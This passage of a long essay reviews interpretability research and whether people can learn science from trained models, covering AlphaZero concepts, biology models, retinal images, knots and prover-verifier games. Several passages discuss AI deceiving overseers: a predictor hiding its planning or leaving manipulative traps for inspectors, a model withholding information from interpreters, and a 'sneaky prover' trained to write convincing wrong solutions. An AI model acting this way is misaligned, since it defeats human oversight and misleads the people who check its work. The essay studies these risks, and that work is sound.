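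To test this, they subtract the 27.6-day feature from the day's activations, which leaves (0, 0), and run the rest of the network again. If the predicted height falls from 5.2 metres to 4.8, the feature was contributing 0.4 metres. They can also add the feature on an ordinary day and see whether the prediction rises. If the prediction doesn't change in either test, the feature only accompanies whatever the network uses. *Towards monosemanticity*, a 2023 summary of work at Anthropic, points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

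Researchers can use these interventions to learn what causes the prediction, but not what causes the tide. The network might be tracking something else that happens to repeat every 27.6 days. Researchers need the theory of gravity, or further measurements, to establish that a closer Moon raises the water.

### Are single neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because real neurons seemed much harder to interpret than the ones in this example. *Towards monosemanticity* describes a neuron that activates in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever they won't interfere with each other. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

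Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks this was mostly a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, counted separately because the two can mean different things. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% figure depends on what people count as "one thing".

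The most famous example of a tangled neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to the two, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage. He also found a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these responses were unrelated.

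Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

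Readable neurons would let people avoid using a sparse autoencoder and the mistakes it introduces. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and had used neurons to trace circuits (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The measurements published in November partly address Potts's criticism. Hilton's is harder to address, because people can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

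Two of the leading groups have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to concentrate on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models for bad intentions that they don't put into words. These are sensible priorities for companies whose agents have already misbehaved, but catching a problem requires much less insight into a model than microscope AI does.

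### Could anyone read a whole model?

Olah imagined interpretability as a compiler run backwards, which would turn a network into code that people can understand. He accepted that the code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. His colleague Gabriel Goh added that the code should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

A faithful account of that length might not give anyone understanding. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of code that a computer could check but people could not understand. The Linux kernel is easier to understand because programmers designed its parts to be separate and people who understand each part can explain it to others, whereas nobody designed the parts of a neural network.

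Larger models also seem to give researchers more to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main part of one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a small group called inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons must stay on in 23 models to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, that number rose only 1.4-fold, although the models tested covered a much narrower range of sizes.

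The best reply to the objection that models are too large to read is that people don't have to read all of a model to learn from it. A doctor with one question about a disease needs only the circuit behind the relevant predictions, and researchers can intervene on it to measure how much of a prediction it accounts for. A circuit that explained 80% of a model's success could be a very useful theory. Size is a bigger problem for checking safety, because developers who want to verify that a model contains no planning have to examine all of it.

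### Would its concepts make sense to people?

In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for proper concepts and rely on muddled ones. He expected more capable models to have clearer concepts until they reach about human level, after which the concepts might stay clear but become "quite alien".

When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, Olah guessed that it has concepts that human players lack. He hoped people could still learn them with effort, and expected the effort to increase gradually as systems improve. Krenn is more worried. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) for 30 November, again summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that he expects computers will, probably soon, produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand, and that he calls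 this the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, proposed Go as a test of the idea. Players had learned a lot from strong programs by studying their moves and their estimates of who was winning, but Filan knew of no Go knowledge that came from examining a program's internals. He wasn't sure how hard people had tried. Researchers have since extracted concepts from the internals of the program AlphaZero and taught them to chess grandmasters, so the Go example is now weaker evidence against the idea.

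Cammarata's results fit the part of Olah's curve in which better models become clearer. When he gave InceptionV1 a more modern design, with the same size and training data, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. But that network was trained on photographs of things people have names for, and language models are trained on human writing, which helps explain why people recognise many of their concepts. There is no similar reason to expect a model trained on protein sequences or gravitational-wave data to organise its knowledge in a human way, and the evidence for readable concepts is weakest for these models, which scientists would most like to learn from.

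Some of the new tools would miss unfamiliar concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a technique that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They think these concepts make up a small part of the model's processing, and that a much larger part is automatic. Someone looking for a concept that has no word yet would probably have to search the larger part.

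### Would anyone wait?

Interpreting a model takes longer than using it. In 2025 Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits they could see, even for a prompt of tens of words. A company that insisted on understanding before acting would lose customers to one that simply deployed its model. Olah mostly agreed. He thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents, and put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for problems before release.

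Hubinger thought that whether microscope AI could compete with agents depended on the job. It can't control a robot's hand, and it doesn't help with thousands of small decisions that are each worth too little to justify paying a person. It might compete where people make a few very important decisions, such as how to run a company or direct a research programme, because the cost of involving a human is small in those cases. People could also use what they learned from the model to build other systems safely. If one group of developers had a large enough lead, that group might manage without agents for some time.

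Microscope AI has not replaced agents. AI companies have deployed agents widely, and Lindsey cites cyber exploits against real people and systems as one reason Anthropic needs interpretability now. But scientists can still study a model that other people are using. A biologist can look for a theory of protein folding inside AlphaFold while thousands of laboratories rely on its predictions, and no competitor gains by preventing this. This more modest version of the proposal doesn't stop anyone from deploying agents, but it still offers people a way to learn from models.

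Reading a model is also taking less human labour. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents do much of the work, running experiments on neurons and writing the descriptions, but people then have to decide whether to believe the agents.

### Can a model that only predicts still plan?

Hubinger himself raised the most serious doubt about the safety of microscope AI. A model that can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation probably has to do a form of planning. For example, a model that accurately predicts a chess champion's moves has to be good at finding strong moves. The same could be true of a model that predicts what companies or governments will do.

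Hubinger considers it an open question whether researchers can meaningfully distinguish modelling the world from searching for ways to achieve a goal. Even if they can, their tools have to detect the search before the model becomes able to hide it. Hubinger also mentions Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain goal-directed reasoning that distorts its predictions. No computer could run this idealised predictor, so the argument may not apply to real models.

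Byrnes distinguished between working out what somebody else would do and choosing outputs for their effects. A model can do the first without the second. The chess model reports a move because the champion is likely to play it, and gains nothing if the reader believes it. But Byrnes did not know of a training procedure that guarantees that a model will work this way. He half-joked that developers could train the model in an underground bunker, cut the power, then dig it up and inspect it, but he thought an ambitious system might still have left manipulative traps for the inspectors on its hard drive.

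Training a model on a narrower subject reduces the risk. One commenter suggested giving the model almost no information about our universe, and Byrnes replied that such a model couldn't help anyone understand Alzheimer's disease. Many scientific models fall between that extreme and a general language model. Protein sequences don't contain anything that plans, so a model that learns to predict them is unlikely to represent a planner, and people could still learn some biology from it. The risk is much greater with a language model, because it is trained on the writings of people, who plan all the time.

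### Who checks an automated interpreter?

People who use an AI system to interpret a model have to trust that system. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that lets the second copy rebuild the activations but misleads a human reader.

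The descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers confirmed their main examples by other methods. Still, a readable description is not good evidence by itself, because sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

People can test a description of a neuron without trusting whoever wrote it. If a neuron is described as responding to Colorado, anyone can write a new sentence about Colorado, run the network on it and see what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues ran several such tests. Using only the descriptions, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. AI systems could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than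 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is more convincing, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such passages.

People can also check a random sample of the descriptions. If they test 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But an automated interpreter is likely to make more mistakes with unfamiliar concepts, which are rare in a random sample and are the ones people most want to learn from. Scientists should therefore test the strangest descriptions more heavily, and use experiments on the world as well as on the network.

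## What people have learned by interpreting scientific models

Researchers have tried to turn what a trained model has learned into human knowledge in chess, biology, medicine and mathematics. Some have only recovered what people already knew, others have found a new hypothesis, and a few have found an explanation that passed an independent check, such as a proof or a test on new data. In the tide example, finding the 14.8-day cycle would recover existing knowledge, since sailors have long known about spring tides. The link between the 27.6-day cycle and the Moon's distance would be a hypothesis until somebody checked it against measured tides.

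### Finding what people already knew

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players use. They found strong matches for many of these ideas, none of which the network contained before training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) notes that other researchers have used sparse autoencoders on chess-playing networks to recover facts as basic as where the pieces stand.

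These studies were useful tests of the tools, though they were not meant to teach anyone chess. If a method reliably finds concepts that people can check, people have more reason to trust it when it finds one they don't recognise.

Biologists have had similar results. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University introduced InterPLM, a set of sparse autoencoders for a protein model trained to fill in missing amino acids. In a single layer they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. One feature picked out a short pattern that was absent from a protein's entry in the main database, and another database confirmed it.

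Goodfire and the Arc Institute did similar work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Some of its features mark the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Another responds to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a kind of immune memory.

It is striking that these models learned to represent genes and viruses without anyone labelling them. But researchers identified most of the features by comparing them with what biologists already knew, and this method can't identify a feature that matches nothing they know. Such a feature could be a discovery or noise, and researchers would have to do experiments to find out. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page offers interpretable predictions for 4.2 million human genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database. When biologists don't yet know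 what a variant does, the prediction is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They first checked whether such ideas were likely to exist by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of about 5%. The board positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the human ones by the same measure, so the extra directions probably came from how the network processed them. The count is only a rough guide, because a direction need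 not correspond to an idea anybody could use.

To find individual concepts, the researchers compared plans. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations, which produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers recorded the activations at each step of both and looked for a list of weights, *v*, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

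at every step. Here *z*⁺ is the set of activations in the preferred line and *z*⁻ the set in an inferior one, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The method favours lists in which most of the weights are zero.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has three neurons. Over two steps, their activations are (5, 2, 7) and (6, 2, 1) in the preferred line, and (3, 2, 7) and (2, 2, 4) in the inferior one. Only the first neuron is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the weights (1, 0, 0) would give that line a higher total at both steps. Some plans succeed by preventing something, so the researchers also looked for weights that gave a lower total for the preferred line.

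This procedure needs no human labels, but it produces many vectors that are useless or represent familiar ideas. To focus on advanced play, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. They then filtered the vectors in two ways.

The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. For each concept vector, they collected "prototypes", positions where AlphaZero's preferred line fits the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training helped the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the concepts.

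They then tested whether each concept was new to people by trying to rebuild its vector, first from the main directions in human games and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so less than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

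Four grandmasters who have held world championship titles then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

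| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Each studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but its own breakdown implies at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

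The cause of the gain is much less clear, because the study had no control group, such as other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. The researchers did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero. Training it on a concept's prototypes also improved its choices in random positions, so some of what it learned was general. The grandmasters may likewise have learned to look for the counterintuitive kind of move AlphaZero tends to make. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

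One of their puzzles shows what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead puts it on g5 and retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, even though it seems to give Black a free move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

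People can therefore explain this move and say what would change the outcome, but the concept behind it is harder to explain. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, which would fit much good chess, and they concede that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. That suggests a skill the grandmaster could partly use but nobody could state precisely. The claim that the concepts are both new and learnable is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

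Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, worked on putting such ideas into words. They score an explanation of a move by how well the pattern it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly poorly, often because they only described what was on the board. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the same models look for properties that appear after one move but not after another, and it nearly tripled the models' average score. But the method compares lines of play without looking inside the chess program. The scoring is also automatic, so it doesn't show whether a player would learn anything from the explanations.

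### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company then used Pleiades to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood samples. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

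Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a 2026 attempt to find out how an Alzheimer's classifier works. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to matter most. Simple programs could recover both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment from the model's last layer. But when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder and traced which features affected the diagnosis, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

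The researchers then tested fragment length without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. A simple statistical model based on those 11 scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similar models scored 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using estimates of which cells the DNA came from. A model that used all three scored 0.84.

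With only 25 people, these scores are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79. The two intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better marker.

Fragment length may also predict the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, blood that stands too long before processing picks up longer pieces of DNA from bursting white cells, so differences in how clinics handled samples could look like a sign of Alzheimer's. Goodfire says its tools can't distinguish disease biology from such artefacts. The fragment-length signal carried over to a separate study, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one clinic. The final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which could mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but an artefact of the Alzheimer's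 studies would give the same result.

So far this is a hypothesis with one encouraging test, so Goodfire is premature in calling it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The hypothesis is still useful because it gives biologists a quantity they can measure cheaply and a reason to measure it. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way.

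### Male and female retinas

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. It scored 0.97 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had replicated the result.

Other networks have since succeeded, though less well. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reached a score of 0.80 with a varied group of patients. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports 0.93, but the network was 86.5% accurate on photographs like those it had learned from and only 78.6% accurate on photographs from another clinic. Male and female retinas evidently differ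 in these photographs, but the networks did not identify the differences in a way that doctors could use.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find the differences between male and female eyes and teach people to recognize them. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. They also altered photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

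The researchers used these pictures only to come up with hypotheses. They wrote down 14, such as that male eyes have more vessel branches, and tested each one in 100 new photographs. Nine differences were statistically significant. (Their results show a tenth, in how much of the central retina the vessels cover, which they did not test again.) They measured the nine in another 400 photographs and found five of them again. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more junctions, more vessel coverage in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

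The differences were much smaller the second time. The gap in the number of branches, for example, fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. With a gap that small, someone shown one male and one female eye who guessed that the one with more branches was male would be right only about 58% of the time. If the researchers had stopped after the first 100 photographs, they would have reported four false leads and greatly exaggerated the rest.

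Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs and tried to pick the male eye in each. Both groups did about as well as guessing. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%. The lesson included 50 practice pairs with feedback, and no group practised without learning the signs, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

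Surprisingly, the ophthalmologists' training gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to telling male from female day-old chicks, a job that professionals spend years learning. In an earlier experiment, novices matched the professionals once they knew a simple feature to look for. The difficult part may be finding the sign, and the network helped with that here.

An independent test supported the five signs, so they are more than a hypothesis. But they only describe some differences between male and female retinas, without explaining why those differences exist, and the researchers did not test whether the network itself uses the signs. The researchers chose sex as a test case because medical records already include it.

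A follow-up on eye damage from diabetes has so far produced only a hypothesis. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,967 photographs of affected eyes. The saliency maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, but the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the centre of the retina, and men of abnormal vessel growth. They stress that the maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features it responds to in those parts, and that other studies need to test the idea.

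### A theorem about knots

The clearest success is the work on knots that Duede discusses. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on the relationship between a knot's geometry and its signature. According to *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the team gave a fairly small network 2.7 million knots, each with 12 quantities that describe the geometry of the space around it.

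They then measured how strongly the network's predictions responded to small changes in each quantity, and three stood out. To check this, they trained a second network on those three alone and found that the three quantities contained nearly all the information about the signature, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains.

The three quantities describe the surface of a very thin tube around the knot. The mathematicians combined them into one number, the slope, which roughly measures how much the tube twists as it follows the knot. They first conjectured that twice the signature is close to the slope:

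|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

Here σ(*K*) is the signature of the knot *K*, vol(*K*) is the volume of the space around it, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. This turned out to be false. By adding more and more twists to parts of a knot, the mathematicians could make the left side grow without limit while the volume stayed below a fixed value. The extra twists create very short loops in the surrounding space. A quantity called the injectivity radius, inj(*K*), becomes small when there are such loops, and it had also had some influence on the network's predictions. Including it gave a statement they could prove, which *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory up to then:

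|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

The proof in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) shows why the two numbers are close. A knot can be the edge of many surfaces, much as a loop of wire can be the edge of many soap films. The mathematicians show that at least one of these surfaces is fairly simple, with a complexity of at most a constant times vol(*K*)/inj(*K*)³, and that its edge twists by the even number closest to the slope. An older theorem shows that, for any such surface, the signature equals half this twist plus a correction that depends on how complicated the surface is. The correction is small for a simple surface, so the signature is close to half the slope.

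Mathematicians who follow this can explain the relation, say when it weakens, and use it elsewhere. For example, the slope sets a minimum for a knot's genus, another measure of its complexity. This is a full explanation by any of the standards for understanding.

The network's contribution was small, though. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* points out that machine learning only identified three quantities as good predictors of the signature, and that deep learning doesn't usually outperform simpler statistical methods on this kind of problem. The researchers also barely had to interpret the network's internals. They measured its sensitivity to 12 inputs that mathematicians had already named, then worked out the relation themselves.

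### Features a model contains but doesn't use

Researchers can find a real concept inside a model and still be wrong about its role. Goodfire might have made this mistake with Pleiades if it had stopped after decoding methylation from the model's last layer.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) warn about the same problem, that a network can encode a concept that has no effect on its moves. They therefore also strengthened concepts inside the network to see how its choices changed.

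Saliency maps can mislead people more badly. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random ones. A map that reflects what a network has learned should then change completely, but some popular kinds of map hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers. One was Guided Grad-CAM, which Delavari and colleagues used in both of their retinal studies. Such maps may partly trace the most visible edges in a picture, which in a retinal photograph are the blood vessels and the optic disc. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that several widely used methods for scoring a network's inputs can do no better than guessing when used to answer some questions about how the network behaves.

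This matters more for the diabetes study, which relies on the maps alone, than for the study of healthy eyes, where the researchers tested every idea on new photographs. A misleading map could have wasted those researchers' time but was unlikely to give them a false result. In the diabetes study, the maps did differ between men and women, which visible edges don't easily explain, but the researchers examined only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

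### How much people recovered

People and networks can be roughly compared on how well they tell male retinas from female ones. A network's score of 0.73 means that, given a random male eye and a random female eye, it has a 73% chance of rating the male eye as more male. The ophthalmologists did almost the same task and were right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for the network that had suggested the signs and 97% for Poplin's. Delavari and colleagues think people may have learned all they could from the small network. But Poplin's network learned from over 500 times as many photographs, and people's advantage over guessing was only about a third as large as that network's.

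In chess, people have recovered an even smaller part. After studying 13 concepts, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The search could find only concepts that correspond to a weighted sum of activations, and AlphaZero may store others in more complicated ways. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined another grandmaster-level network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' methods miss.

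The knot and retina projects succeeded under similar conditions. Both groups asked a narrow question, and both included experts who could turn a vague clue into something precise enough to measure or prove. They could also check the answer without relying on the network. The Alzheimer's work has a narrow question and the right experts, but it still needs a large enough test.

In all three projects, the network pointed researchers to something people could already describe. Mathematicians knew about the geometry of the tube around a knot, doctors could already count vessel branches, and cancer researchers were already studying the lengths of DNA fragments in blood. Only the AlphaZero researchers tried to teach people concepts that had no name, and they still can't say exactly what those concepts are.

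## AI systems that explain their own results

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas could learn only from its moves, because AlphaZero can't answer questions. Since language models can answer questions, people could ask one to explain what it has learned instead of searching its internals.

### A model that teaches

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for agentic interpretability, in which a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over a conversation of many turns. The paper came from Google DeepMind, where Been Kim had also worked on the AlphaZero study. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, which can be as simple as remembering that they have never heard of gravitational waves. The person gradually learns how the model behaves.

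The main example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would question a chess player and might find that they understand sacrifices but struggle with slow positional play. It would then set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, since the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought people learn most from tasks they can manage only with help. If a concept had no name, AlphaZero could invent one so that the two could discuss it.

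A conversation covers only what comes up in it, so this approach is less complete than researchers hope direct inspection of a network can be. It also depends on the model's cooperation, since a deceptive model could withhold information. Kim and colleagues think direct inspection may suit safety-critical work better. They also suggest combining the two methods. Researchers could switch off part of a network while asking the model what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to give answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

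Even an honest model may explain its own behaviour poorly. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers who talk fluently but can't state the rules of their grammar. In such cases, a person and the model would have to investigate the model's behaviour together.

Such a tutor is hard to evaluate because it responds to each learner's answers. Researchers can show the same saliency map to a hundred people, but a tutor would give them a hundred different lessons. If one person learned more than the others, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the tutor, the person's background or a lucky question. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. That would cost little, but a language model might easily follow an explanation that baffles a person.

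Kim and colleagues accept that the most important tests measure what people can do after studying a concept. A chess player could try to recognise the concept in new positions, or researchers could check whether the player's rating rises. These tests would show that the player had learned something useful, but a player could pass both by intuition, so researchers should also ask the player to explain the concept. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment with learners.

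### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A more modest goal is for a model to write solutions that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI worked on this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They began by rewarding a model only for correct final answers, which neither favoured nor discouraged obscure writing. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Hired checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

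To make the solutions easier to check, the researchers had the model play a game against a much smaller one, called the verifier. The large model, called the prover, had two roles. In the helpful role, it was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In the sneaky role, it was trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the verifier to tell right from wrong using problems with known answers, then trained the prover against it. As the verifier got better at spotting wrong solutions, the sneaky ones had to become subtler.

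If *v* is the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, the game aims for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct, and *v* = 1.
- **Soundness:** *v* = 0 for every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Real models only come close to these. The size of the verifier also matters. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

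The hired checkers took no part in the training, yet they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. But the readable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

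The game also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. People caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right, and continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. If developers have trained a model to persuade, an explanation that convinces people or programs is therefore weak evidence that the result is correct.

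In these experiments, "legible" means that a checker can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Nobody tested whether the checkers could explain a solution or use its method on another problem. The Riemann proof is checkable in this sense, since Lean accepts it, but mathematicians still ask why the theorem is true. The training also needs problems with known answers, which aren't available for new discoveries. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to write clearly about solved problems would also write clearly about unsolved ones, but they did not test this.

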